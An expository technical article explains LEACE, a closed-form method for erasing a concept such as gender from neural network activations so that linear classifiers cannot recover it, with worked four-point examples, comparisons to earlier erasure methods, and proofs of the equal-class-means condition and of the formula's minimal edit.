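# LEACE: Least-Squares Concept Erasure in Closed Form

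## Concepts in model activations and what it means to erase one

Least-squares concept erasure, or LEACE, is a formula for editing the numbers inside a machine-learning model so that no linear classifier can recover a chosen piece of information from them, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that it changes those numbers the least among edits of its kind. Engineers want such a tool when they don't want gender or race to sway a classifier's decisions, and researchers use it to see what a model can no longer do once a concept is removed.

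### Representations and probes

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which passes a list of numbers to the next. This list is the input's representation at that layer, also called an activation or embedding. A language model has one list per token (a word or piece of a word). In the base version of BERT, a 2018 language model used in many erasure experiments, each list has 768 entries. We can treat a list with d entries as a point X in d-dimensional space.

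The entries are unlabelled, and a single entry rarely corresponds to anything a person would name. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, describes individual units that respond strongly to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore tend to look for directions in the space, meaning weighted mixtures of all the entries. The survey loosely defines a concept as a unit of information that one can recognise again in different contexts. Erasure needs something more concrete, a set of inputs with a label on each. For example, somebody labels every biography as being about a man or a woman, or every word by its part of speech. Mathematically, those labels, written Z, are the concept. If they are inaccurate, what the eraser removes will only roughly match the intended concept.

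To find out whether a representation carries a concept, researchers train a probe. They run the model over labelled inputs, store the representations from one layer, train a separate classifier to predict the label from them, and measure how well it does (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*). A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the representation's entries and adds a constant. If it does better than always guessing the most common label, the representation carries some information about the concept.

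A probe's accuracy doesn't show whether the model uses the concept. As Belinkov points out, the probe and the model learn separately, so a good probe shows only that the information is there. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT uses a concept by removing it from the model's representations and measuring the effect on word predictions. A linear probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase 85% of the time, against 59% for always guessing the most common answer. When that information was removed, BERT's accuracy at predicting words went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing part-of-speech information at the same point in the network harmed BERT's predictions much more, although both kinds of information were easy to decode.

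Fairness is a more practical motive. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) give the examples of hiring and loan approval, where decisions should not depend on the applicant's race, gender or age. Many classifiers end in a linear layer. If no linear classifier can recover gender from the vectors that reach that layer, the layer cannot recover it either. *Null It Out* adds that preventing linear recovery is not in general equivalent to satisfying other fairness criteria, such as equality of opportunity, though it correlates with them.

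LEACE aims to make a concept unreadable to linear predictors, a condition called linear guardedness. It holds when no linear predictor of the concept Z from the activations X achieves a lower convex loss than the best constant guess, which ignores X. A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions, and convex losses, whose curves never bend downwards, include the cross-entropy loss that most classifiers train on. Nonlinear predictors may still recover the concept. After Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from a set of word vectors, a linear classifier predicted it with 49.3% accuracy, which is chance, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

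One reason to limit erasure to linear information is that the problem is tractable. Another is that many concepts do seem to lie along linear directions. Barez and colleagues count the success of linear probes across many models and concepts as support for a weak version of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that some concepts have linear representations. They also list substantial counterexamples, so we can't assume that a given concept is represented linearly.

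### The vocabulary on four points

A four-point dataset from an appendix to *LEACE* can illustrate every quantity the method needs. Each point has two coordinates and belongs to one of two classes.

| Point | X₁ | X₂ | Class | One-hot label Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | plus | (1, 0) |
| B | 1 | 0 | minus | (0, 1) |
| C | −1 | 0 | plus | (1, 0) |
| D | −1 | −2 | minus | (0, 1) |

A *one-hot label* represents one of k classes as a row of k entries, with a 1 in the position of that class and 0 everywhere else. If the classes are noun, verb and adjective, the label for a verb is (0, 1, 0). This encoding doesn't impose an order on the classes.

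The *mean* is the average of each coordinate. It is (0, 0) for all four points, (0, 1) for the plus class, A and C, and (0, −1) for the minus class.

*Covariance* measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. It is the average, over the data, of the product of their deviations from their means. For X₁ and X₂ this is (2 + 0 + 0 + 2)/4 = 1, so they tend to be high together. The covariance of a quantity with itself is its variance, which is 1 for X₁ and 2 for X₂.

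*Cross-covariance* is the same calculation between a coordinate of X and a coordinate of Z. The first label coordinate has mean ½, so its deviations are ½, −½, ½ and −½. Its covariance with X₂ is (1 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = ½, and its covariance with X₁ is 0 because the terms cancel. The values for all pairs form the d × k matrix Σ_XZ. Here its rows are (0, 0) and (½, −½), so only the second coordinate of X covaries with the class.

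A *projection* is a linear map that gives the same result whether it is applied once or twice. Setting X₂ to zero is a projection. It moves A from (1, 2) to (1, 0), and applying it again leaves A there. Its range, the space it maps onto, is the horizontal axis, and its kernel, the set of vectors it sends to zero, is the vertical axis. The projection is orthogonal because it moves points at right angles to its range. The map that sends (a, b) to (a, a) is also a projection, with the same kernel but a diagonal line as its range. It is oblique because it moves points vertically, as when it takes A to (1, 1), and the vertical is not at right angles to the diagonal.

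Before any edit, a linear probe with weights −1 and 1 computes X₂ − X₁, which is 1 for A and C and −1 for B and D. It classifies every point correctly, even though X₁ alone has no relation to the class. Setting X₂ to zero makes A coincide with B and C with D, so no classifier can tell the classes apart. The edit moves the points by an average squared distance of (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2.

### Earlier ways to erase a concept linearly

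The first attempts at concept erasure relied on human intuition. As Ravfogel and colleagues recount, Tolga Bolukbasi and co-workers in 2016 used the differences between word vectors for pairs such as *he* and *she* to define a "gender subspace", then removed it from the vectors by projection. In 2019, Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg showed that this hid the bias but left much of it recoverable.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, learns the directions from data instead. It trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects away the direction the classifier relies on, and repeats until no new classifier does better than guessing the majority class. INLP can remove too much. On the four points, the first classifier has weights (−1, 1). Projecting that direction away puts all four points on the diagonal, where the plus class averages (½, ½) and the minus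 class (−½, −½). The class is still partly predictable, so INLP removes the diagonal as well, which leaves every point at the origin. This erases everything along with the concept, although dropping X₂ would have been enough. Real data have more dimensions, but INLP can still remove many of them. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors, and later work on BERT needed about 100. Each round for a two-class concept removes another dimension, and it is hard to know what else that dimension carried.

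Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, recast the problem as a game, with a method called RLACE. One player picks a linear predictor to lower the loss, and the other picks an orthogonal projection, which may remove only a fixed number of directions, to raise it. When the loss is squared error and the label is a single number, the game has an exact solution, which is to remove the direction of the covariance between representation and label. In the four-point example, this is the X₂ axis. INLP would first remove the best regressor's direction, which is generally a different one, so it removes more than it needs to. For classification they found no formula, so they enlarged the set of allowed projections to a convex one and alternated gradient steps between the two players. Removing a single direction this way reduced a gender classifier's accuracy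 on BERT representations from 99% to chance. However, RLACE needs a new optimisation run for every concept and every set of representations, the number of directions has to be chosen beforehand, and the result depends on how well the optimisation goes.

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, proposed mean projection, which needs no classifier. It subtracts one class mean from the other and projects along the difference, which leaves both classes with the same mean. On the four points the difference is (0, 2), so the method drops X₂ in one step. With n classes it takes n − 1 steps. They supported the method with geometry and experiments, but noted that a few outliers can pull a mean away from most of its class. Suppose one class has the values 1, 1, 1 and −3 and the other −1, −1, −1 and 3. Both means are zero, but the sign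 alone still predicts three labels in four correctly. Such outliers are a problem if we count classification errors but not if we use a convex loss, because linear guardedness holds exactly when the class means are equal.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), from Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, applies a singular value decomposition to the cross-covariance matrix, splitting it into directions ranked by strength. It then discards the directions of X that covary most with the label, and the user sets a threshold that determines how many to discard. Shao and colleagues remark that their projection keeps the distance from the original vectors minimal. This is true only in the sense that an orthogonal projection maps each vector to the nearest point in the projection's own range. Neither they nor the inventors of mean projection considered whether projecting onto a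 different range could erase the concept equally well while changing the vectors less.

### What LEACE added

Nora Belrose, David Schneider-Joseph, Shauli Ravfogel, Ryan Cotterell, Edward Raff and Stella Biderman presented LEACE in 2023 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They were affiliated with EleutherAI (a research group known for open language models), Bar-Ilan University, ETH Zürich and the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Ravfogel was the first author of INLP and RLACE, and Cotterell co-authored RLACE, so LEACE in part repairs methods that two of them had helped develop.

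Belrose and colleagues proved that a concept is linearly guarded if and only if every class has the same mean representation. It follows that mean projection already achieved linear guardedness, and so did SAL, provided that it discards every direction in which X covaries with the label, though the inventors of these methods had not been able to prove it. Belrose and colleagues also derived a formula for the affine edit that erases the concept while changing the representation least. An affine edit multiplies the representation by a matrix and adds a constant shift, and the formula computes both from means and covariances, without a training loop. The smallest edit is generally an oblique projection, and earlier authors missed it because they had all assumed an orthogonal one. Because the edit is small, Belrose and colleagues could also apply it at every layer of a language model in turn,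 which they called concept scrubbing.

LEACE is still in use. It is the main eraser in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), a study of how attributes leak from embeddings that several tasks share.

A concept eraser edits activations as they pass through the network and leaves the weights unchanged, so the model forgets nothing, and removing the eraser restores the original model. Machine unlearning originally had a different goal, which was to remove the influence of specific training samples, according to *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning* (2026). Knowledge editing typically rewrites the weights that store a fact.

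To erase a concept, a practitioner first states the condition that the edited representations must meet, then computes the eraser that meets it while changing the representations as little as possible. Because the true means and covariances are unknown, they fit the eraser to data, then apply it at one layer or at every layer. They adapt it if the concept is correlated with the model's task, or if the true label is available when the model runs. Finally, they check on held-out data that the concept has been erased.

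## The condition for a concept to be linearly erased

Checking linear guardedness directly would require testing every linear predictor under every convex loss. *LEACE* proves that it is enough to check whether the class means are equal. The proof takes a few lines of algebra and also shows which predictors the guarantee doesn't cover.

### The loss of a constant guess

A predictor that ignores the representation has to give the same answer for every input. The best it can do is the constant with the lowest average loss, and Belrose and colleagues call that loss the trivially attainable loss:

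L_τ = min over b of E[ℓ(b, Z)]

Here E is the average over the data, ℓ is the loss, and b is the constant answer, which has one score per class. Cross-entropy loss turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The loss is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. With two equally common classes, the best constant gives each a probability of ½, and L_τ is log 2, about 0.693. If one class makes up 90% of the data, the best constant gives it a probability of 0.9, and L_τ falls to 0.325.

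A linear predictor has the form η(x) = b + Wx, where W is a matrix of weights. Setting W to zero makes the predictor constant, so the best linear predictor's expected loss is at most L_τ, the lowest expected loss a constant predictor can achieve. X linearly guards Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor has an expected loss below L_τ.

*LEACE* formally defines X as guarding Z if, among all random vectors that could accompany the labels, X makes the best predictor's loss as high as possible. This is equivalent to requiring that no predictor on X achieve a loss below L_τ, the lowest loss a constant predictor can achieve. The best predictor's loss never exceeds L_τ, because constant predictors are always available, and it equals L_τ for the all-zero vector, because every predictor is constant on it. The highest possible value is therefore L_τ, and X reaches it exactly when no predictor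 does better. The argument works for any set of predictors that includes the constants, linear or not.

### Guardedness and usable information

The formal notion of guardedness comes from Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, who built it on a theory of usable information by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. In classical information theory, an encrypted message has as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text, since a reader with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Xu and colleagues instead fix a set V of predictors that the reader may use. The V-information from X to Z is the amount by which seeing X lowers the best achievable cross-entropy loss:

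I_V(X → Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z | X)

H_V(Z) is the lowest loss that predictors in V can achieve without X, and H_V(Z | X) is the lowest loss they can achieve with X. If V contains every predictor, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. Processing X can never increase mutual information, but it can increase V-information when V is smaller, as decrypting a message does for a human reader.

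Ravfogel and colleagues say that a function ε-guards X against Z if the remaining V-information is below ε, where V is the set of log-linear models (linear scores followed by a softmax). Since H_V(Z) is L_τ for cross-entropy, guardedness in the sense of *LEACE*, restricted to that loss, means that the V-information is exactly zero. *LEACE* requires guardedness under all convex losses, but for linear predictors this is equivalent to requiring it under cross-entropy alone.

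### Five equivalent conditions

Suppose the concept has k classes, each with nonzero probability, and X has a finite mean. Then these conditions are equivalent:

1. X linearly guards Z.
2. For every convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant.
3. Every class has the same mean representation: E[X | Z = j] = E[X] for every j.
4. Every coordinate of X has zero covariance with every coordinate of the one-hot label: Σ_XZ = 0.
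5. Every linear score has the same average in every class.

The argument about the all-zero vector already links guardedness to the optimality of constants. The rest of the proof starts from the class means.

Equal means are enough because of Jensen's inequality: for a convex function, the average of the function's values is at least its value at the average. Take squaring and the numbers −1 and 3. The average of the squares is 5, and the square of the average is 1. Now take any linear predictor b + Wx and consider one class j at a time. The label is the same throughout the class, so the loss is a convex function of the prediction alone, and

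E[ℓ(b + WX, j) | Z = j] ≥ ℓ(b + W·E[X | Z = j], j).

The right-hand side is the loss after replacing every member of the class with the class mean. If all the class means equal the overall mean μ, the prediction on the right is the same constant, b + Wμ, for every class. Averaged over the classes, the linear predictor's loss is at least the loss of this constant, which is at least L_τ.

To prove that equal means are also necessary, we need only one convex loss under which unequal means help the predictor, and cross-entropy is one. Start from the best constant predictor, which gives each class i its true frequency π_i. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score for class i is p_i − Z_i, where p_i is the predicted probability and Z_i is 1 for members of class i and 0 for everyone else. A change in the weight on coordinate X_m changes that score in proportion to X_m. So the slope of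 the average loss in that weight is

E[(π_i − Z_i)·X_m] = π_i·E[X_m] − E[Z_i·X_m] = −Cov(X_m, Z_i).

If the covariance isn't zero, the loss slopes downhill from the constant predictor, so a small step in that direction lowers it. In the four-point example, X₂ has covariance ½ with the plus class, so the slope is −½. Giving X₂ a weight of 0.1 lowers the loss from 0.693 to 0.646. Belrose and colleagues prove this more generally, for any loss whose derivatives meet a few conditions.

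One line connects the covariances to the means. Because Z_j is 1 inside class j and 0 outside it,

Cov(X_i, Z_j) = P(Z = j) · (E[X_i | Z = j] − E[X_i]).

The class probability isn't zero, so the covariance is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. For X₂ and the plus class, the formula gives ½ · (1 − 0) = ½, as before.

The condition on average scores follows from linearity. The average of b + Wx over a class with mean μ is b + Wμ, so classes with equal means have equal average scores. Conversely, each coordinate of X is itself a linear score, so if every linear score has the same average in every class, the class means are equal.

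Because of the necessity proof, checking cross-entropy is enough to check every convex loss. If no linear predictor beats a constant under cross-entropy, the class means are equal, and then no linear predictor beats a constant under any convex loss. The same is not true of the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimise. With the classes labelled +1 and −1, the hinge loss equals 1 minus the label times the score, or zero if that is negative. Suppose X is 1 or −1 equally often, and the majority class, labelled +1, makes up 95% of inputs with X = 1 and 85% of inputs with X = −1. The hinge loss is lowest when the predictor outputs +1 for every input, so a support vector machine's predictions would not depend on X. But the class means of X are about 0.06 and −0.5, and logistic regression, which minimises cross-entropy, would use X to predict the class.

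### What an affine eraser has to do

An affine eraser has the form r(x) = Px + b, where P is a d × d matrix. Adding a constant doesn't affect a covariance, and multiplying by a matrix multiplies the covariance by that matrix, so

Cov(PX + b, Z) = P·Σ_XZ.

The eraser produces linearly guarded representations if and only if PΣ_XZ = 0, which means that the kernel of P contains every column of Σ_XZ. This condition does not depend on the shift b.

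In the four-point example, the columns of Σ_XZ are (0, ½) and (0, −½). Setting X₂ to zero sends both columns to the origin, as does the oblique map from (a, b) to (a, a), so both maps erase the class. The first step of iterative nullspace projection takes (0, ½) to (¼, ¼), which isn't zero, so it left the class partly predictable.

The entries of a one-hot label always add up to 1, so the columns of Σ_XZ add up to the zero vector, and at most k − 1 of them are independent. Removing one direction is therefore enough for a two-class concept, and removing 17 is enough for a set of 18 part-of-speech tags. The condition PΣ_XZ = 0 does not limit how much else is removed, and even the zero matrix satisfies it, so LEACE also minimises the change to the representation.

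Kleindessner, Russell and colleagues (2023) arrived at the same condition in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning*. Principal component analysis (PCA) compresses data by projecting them onto the few directions that preserve them best. Kleindessner and colleagues wanted a compression from which no function could predict a person's demographic group. A linear projection cannot always achieve this, so they considered only linear functions and required those functions to be uncorrelated with the group rather than independent of it. This relaxed goal reduces to requiring that the projected groups have equal means.

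### Concepts measured as numbers

When Z is a numerical quantity, such as a person's age, zero covariance still characterises guardedness, but only under squared loss. At the best constant predictor, the slope of the squared loss with respect to the weight on X_m is −2·Cov(X_m, Z). Because the loss is convex in the weights, the constant is optimal when these slopes are zero. Xu and colleagues showed that V-information for linear predictors with squared loss is proportional to R², the share of variance that a linear regression explains, so a numerical concept is erased when R² is zero. *MidSteer* (2026), a framework for steering generative models by editing their activations, starts from the equivalence between zero covariance and guardedness and treats both erasure and steering as ways of controlling covariance.

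The equivalence fails under other losses. Let X be 1 or −1 with equal probability. When X is 1, let Z be 1 with probability ¾ and −3 with probability ¼, and when X is −1, reverse the signs of these values. The average of Z is 0 in both cases, so the covariance is zero and least-squares regression gives X a coefficient of zero. Under absolute error, the best constant predictor is off by 1.5 on average, while the linear predictor η(x) = x is off by only 1.

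Categories also need one-hot labels rather than numerical codes. Suppose three equally common classes have the codes 1, 2 and 3, and the mean of X in each class is 1, −2 and 1. The covariance between X and the code is zero because the first and third classes cancel, even though the middle class has a different mean. One-hot labels give each class its own column of Σ_XZ, and in this example those columns are nonzero.

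### Ninety per cent accuracy with equal means

The abstract of *LEACE* promises that the method "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". Taken literally, this is false, because the guarantee concerns convex losses and not accuracy. Consider a one-dimensional representation of a concept with two equally common values:

| | X = −9 | X = −1 | X = 1 | X = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
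| Z = 1 | 10% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
| Z = 0 | 0 | 90% | 0 | 10% |

The mean for Z = 1 is 0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · (−9) = 0, and by symmetry the mean for Z = 0 is also 0. All five conditions therefore hold, so no linear predictor does better than a constant one under any convex loss. Yet the rule "guess Z = 1 if X is above 0" is right 90% of the time. This rule is a linear classifier in the ordinary sense, since it applies a cut-off to a linear score.

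Classification accuracy counts every error equally, however far the point is from the cut-off, whereas a convex loss increases with the confidence of the error, at a rate that never slows. If a logistic regression puts a small positive weight on X, the loss falls slightly on each of the nine points in ten that lie on the correct side, but rises by about nine times as much on the tenth. At a weight of 0.1 the average loss is 0.704, already above the constant predictor's 0.693. At a weight of 1, which still classifies 90% of the points correctly, the loss is 1.18.

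The outliers that worried the inventors of mean projection caused a milder version of this problem. *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss* (Ben-David, Loker and colleagues, 2012) shows that, for any convex loss and any error rate ν above zero, there are one-dimensional data that some threshold classifies with error ν, while the predictor that minimises the loss is wrong on almost every point. In these data, a large majority of the points lie close to zero, and a few that look mislabelled lie far out. With ν = 0.1 and the majority at one ninth of the outliers' distance, the construction is the table above, up to scale. At that distance the two groups' effects on the predictor cancel, so the trained predictor is constant. If the majority is closer to zero, standard losses such as cross-entropy make the predictor point the wrong way.

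A linear threshold can be more than 90% accurate even when the class means are equal. If 99% of each class lies at distance 1 on the correct side of the threshold and 1% lies at distance 99 on the wrong side, the means are equal and the threshold is right 99% of the time. Perfect classification is impossible, because if a linear score were above the threshold for every member of one class and below it for every member of the other, the classes would have different average scores and therefore different means.

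How much this matters depends on who might be trying to recover the concept. A standard logistic probe can't recover it from the table's data. Searching directly for the most accurate threshold is easy in one dimension, but Ben-David and colleagues note that the corresponding problem in many dimensions is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Someone could avoid this search here by clipping X to the range from −1 to 1. This moves the class means to 0.8 and −0.8, and a logistic probe then recovers the concept with 90% accuracy. The guarantee doesn't cover clipping because it is nonlinear.

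The hinge loss needs no such step. On the table's data, the best constant has a hinge loss of 1, and so does the predictor η(x) = x, whose loss is 0 on 90% of points and 10 on the rest. The theorem holds because no predictor has a lower loss than the constant, but a support vector machine without a penalty on its weights could return η(x) = x, which is right 90% of the time. With cross-entropy or squared loss, the constant is the only best predictor.

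Rankings can leak the concept too. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other, with ties counting half. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* warns that a linear score can still be informative by this measure when the class means are equal. In the table, the score X has an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.5 for a useless score.

### Equal average scores and unequal decisions

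Belrose and colleagues describe equal average scores as statistical parity, a term that usually refers to a fairness criterion for decisions. Kleindessner and colleagues call that criterion demographic parity and define it as an equal probability of a positive decision in every group. Suppose a bank approves loans when the score X in the table is above 0. Both groups have an average score of 0, but the bank approves 90% of one group and 10% of the other. Linear guardedness equalises a linear model's average output across groups, but it doesn't control how often that output exceeds a threshold.

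For some data, linear erasure also prevents nonlinear functions from telling the groups apart. Kleindessner and colleagues proved that if two groups follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance matrix, equal means make the distributions identical. Equal covariance is essential. For example, if two equally common Gaussian groups have mean 0 and standard deviations of 1 and 3, a cut-off at about 1.6 identifies the group correctly 62% of the time, because the wider group has more members beyond it.

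Ravfogel and colleagues proposed a second definition of guardedness that does bear on decisions. It requires the most accurate linear classifier to beat the accuracy of always guessing the most common class by less than ε. They proved that if the two groups are equally common, the decisions of any yes-or-no linear classifier then differ between the groups by at most 4ε. This gap is the difference in how often the groups get "yes" plus the difference in how often they get "no", so it runs from 0 to 2. In the table, the best threshold has an advantage of 0.4 over guessing and the gap is 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6, which is 4 × 0.4, so the bound can't be tightened. Anyone who needs to promise parity of decisions should therefore check the accuracy of the best threshold, since a loss equal to L_τ doesn't guarantee parity.

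Ravfogel and colleagues motivated the second definition with a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability only slightly above ½, so its accuracy is perfect but its cross-entropy is close to log 2. This shows that one classifier can have both a poor loss and high accuracy, but it doesn't show that accuracy can be high when V-information is low, at least for log-linear models with unlimited weights. Multiplying the classifier's weights by a large number would drive its loss towards zero, so the V-information would be high. The data in the table do show this, because the V-information there is exactly zero and the threshold is still right 90% of the time.

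For reasons like these, Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that anyone claiming guardedness should specify how strong it is. They distinguish equal class means in a sample, failure of one fitted probe, failure of every linear classifier, and full statistical independence between the representation and the concept. In the table's data, the class means are equal and a logistic probe fails, but a linear classifier judged by its accuracy succeeds. LEACE guarantees equal class means, exactly on the data used to fit it and approximately on new data.

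### A second classifier on top of the first

*Log-linear Guardedness* (Ravfogel et al.) examines an argument from earlier work that a linear layer applied after erasure, such as the final layer of a language model that scores every possible next token, cannot bring the concept back because it is linear. This is true of the scores, since a linear function of a guarded representation is also guarded. The argument does not cover the softmax that follows or the choice of the highest-scoring class, because neither is linear.

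A linearly guarded concept can still leak through a classifier's softmax probabilities, as an example with four points shows. Suppose the concept is present at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and absent at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have mean (0, 0), so the concept is linearly guarded. Suppose also that a classifier is trained with four outputs, one per quadrant, and has weight vectors (3, 3), (−3, 3), (−3, −3) and (3, −3). At the point (1, 1) its scores are 6, 0, −6 and 0, and the softmax gives the first output a probability of 0.995. A second classifier can add the first and third probabilities and predict "present" if the sum is above ½, which is correct on all four points. Adding the first and third raw scores would not work, since their sum is 0 at every point.

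Ravfogel and colleagues proved a general version for data in which a set of linear boundaries divides the space into regions that each contain only one value of the concept. They also tested it on BERT representations of short biographies, after using RLACE to remove gender. They trained two stacked log-linear models together to recover gender from the label that the first model assigned. With four to eight possible labels, the pair recovered gender almost perfectly. This is a worst case, because the first model was trained only to help recover gender. Classifiers trained to tell two professions apart leaked much less information about gender through their predictions.

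For a downstream classifier with only two possible answers, they proved that the answers reveal no more about a two-valued concept than the guarded representation does. The proof assumes that the representation is guarded against models that threshold a linear score and output one of two fixed probabilities. Equal class means don't guarantee that protection, so the result doesn't apply if only the means have been matched, even when the downstream task is binary. In the table, for example, the yes-or-no decision "X is above 0" reveals the concept 90% of the time.

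## The LEACE formula and why its edit is the smallest

An affine eraser r(x) = Px + b makes a concept linearly guarded exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0. Many matrices P meet this condition, and some of them destroy far more than others. *LEACE* chooses among them by edit cost, the mean squared distance between the original representation and the edited one. The problem is to

minimise E‖PX + b − X‖² over all P and b, subject to PΣ_XZ = 0.

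The double bars stand for ordinary length. Belrose and colleagues proved that the solution is

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ),

where μ is the mean of X, W is a whitening matrix and Q is an orthogonal projection. We can compute all three from μ, Σ_XZ and Σ_XX, the d × d matrix of covariances among the coordinates of X.

W is the inverse of Σ_XX^½, the square root of Σ_XX. Several symmetric matrices can give Σ_XX when multiplied by themselves, and Σ_XX^½ is the one that stretches or shrinks space along perpendicular axes without flipping any of them. If X doesn't vary at all in some direction, Σ_XX^½ has no inverse, so W is its pseudoinverse, marked by a raised plus sign. The pseudoinverse inverts a matrix in the directions where this is possible and sends the others to zero. W⁺ is Σ_XX^½.

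Q projects onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, the set of all weighted sums of that matrix's columns. These are the directions in whitened space along which the representation covaries with the concept.

To apply the formula to a representation x:

1. Centre it by subtracting μ.
2. Whiten it by multiplying by W. The data now have variance one in every direction in which they vary, and no two directions at right angles are correlated.
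3. Project it with Q, which keeps only the part that lies in the directions related to the concept.
4. Unwhiten that part by multiplying by W⁺, which returns it to the original coordinates.
5. Subtract the result from x.

### The four points, step by step

Belrose and colleagues construct the four-point dataset from two independent signs, X₁ and Z, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and set X₂ = X₁ + Z. Here Z is a single number instead of a one-hot label, so Σ_XZ is the single column (0, 1). Both codings give the same eraser, because Q depends only on the column space, which they share.

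The mean is zero. Σ_XX has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2), and its square root has rows (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 3)/√5. The inverse of that square root is W, with rows (3, −1)/√5 and (−1, 2)/√5. Multiplying W by (0, 1) gives (−1, 2)/√5, or about (−0.45, 0.89). This is the only direction in the whitened space that covaries with the class, and Q projects onto it.

| Point | x | Whitened | Part that Q keeps | Unwhitened | r(x) |
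|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (−0.45, 0.89) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| B | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.45, −0.89) | (0, −1) | (1, 1) |
| C | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.45, 0.89) | (0, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| D | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (0.45, −0.89) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |

The whitened points are the corners of a square, while the original points form a slanted parallelogram. After the edit, A coincides with B and C with D, so here not even a nonlinear classifier can recover the class. The matrix P* = I − W⁺QW has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), so it sends (a, b) to (a, a). Every point moves by 1, so the mean squared distance moved is 1. Setting X₂ to zero also erases the class, but the mean squared distance is then 2.

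### Proof that no affine eraser costs less

*LEACE* contains two proofs. The one given in full here treats each output coordinate as a separate least-squares problem. For now, we assume X and Z have mean zero and leave out the shift b.

Each coordinate of PX is a weighted sum of the coordinates of X, with weights from one row of P. All such sums a·X, where a is a weight vector, can be treated as points in a space where the squared distance between two sums is their mean squared difference. The inner product for this distance is covariance, so two sums are at right angles when they are uncorrelated.

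The objective and the constraint PΣ_XZ = 0 both split up by row. If pᵢ is row i of P, the objective is the sum over i of E(pᵢ·X − Xᵢ)², and row i of PΣ_XZ lists the covariances of pᵢ·X with the coordinates of Z. So for each i we need the weighted sum of X's coordinates that is closest to Xᵢ among those uncorrelated with Z. These allowed sums form a subspace, since adding or rescaling them keeps them uncorrelated with Z. The closest point to Xᵢ in this subspace is its orthogonal projection, so we subtract from Xᵢ its component orthogonal to the subspace.

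The label itself is usually not a weighted sum of the coordinates of X, but its least-squares prediction from X is:

Ẑ = Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁺ X,

where Σ_ZX is the transpose of Σ_XZ. The prediction error Z − Ẑ is uncorrelated with every coordinate of X, as in any least-squares regression. A weighted sum is therefore uncorrelated with Z exactly when it is uncorrelated with Ẑ. It follows that the directions at right angles to the allowed sums are the coordinates of Ẑ and their combinations. To remove them from Xᵢ, we regress Xᵢ on Ẑ and keep the residual. For all coordinates together, the result is

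X − Cov(X, Ẑ) Cov(Ẑ, Ẑ)⁺ Ẑ.

Here Cov(X, Ẑ) = Σ_XX Σ_XX⁺ Σ_XZ, which is just Σ_XZ. The reason is that if X doesn't vary in some direction, it can't covary with Z in that direction, so the columns of Σ_XZ lie where Σ_XX Σ_XX⁺ changes nothing. Also, Cov(Ẑ, Ẑ) = Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁺ Σ_XZ. Substituting these gives

P* = I − Σ_XZ (Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁺ Σ_XZ)⁺ Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁺,

which completes the proof.

This form has no square roots, and we can read it as two regressions. LEACE predicts the concept from the representation, then predicts the representation from that predicted concept, and subtracts the second prediction.

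To check that it agrees with the whitened form, write A for WΣ_XZ. The orthogonal projection onto the column space of any matrix A is A(AᵀA)⁺Aᵀ. Because W² = Σ_XX⁺, the middle factor AᵀA equals Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁺ Σ_XZ, and so

W⁺QW = W⁺W Σ_XZ (Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁺ Σ_XZ)⁺ Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁺.

The factor W⁺W has no effect on Σ_XZ, for the same reason as before, which leaves exactly the matrix that P* subtracts from I.

For the four points, Σ_XX⁻¹ has rows (2, −1) and (−1, 1), so Σ_ZX Σ_XX⁻¹ = (−1, 1), and the middle factor is 1. The matrix to subtract is the column (0, 1) times the row (−1, 1), which has rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). This gives the same P* as before.

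The other proof works in whitened coordinates, rotated so that the first few span the column space of WΣ_XZ. Only those few covary with the concept. Every original coordinate Xᵢ is a weighted sum of the whitened ones, and since these are uncorrelated, each dropped term adds exactly its variance to the mean squared change in Xᵢ. We have to drop the terms that covary with the concept, and dropping or altering any other term would increase the change further.

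This argument uses the square root for convenience, but any factor L with LLᵀ = Σ_XX gives the same eraser. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) derives the eraser from such a factor by writing the size of the edit as the squared distance between two matrices and projecting column by column.

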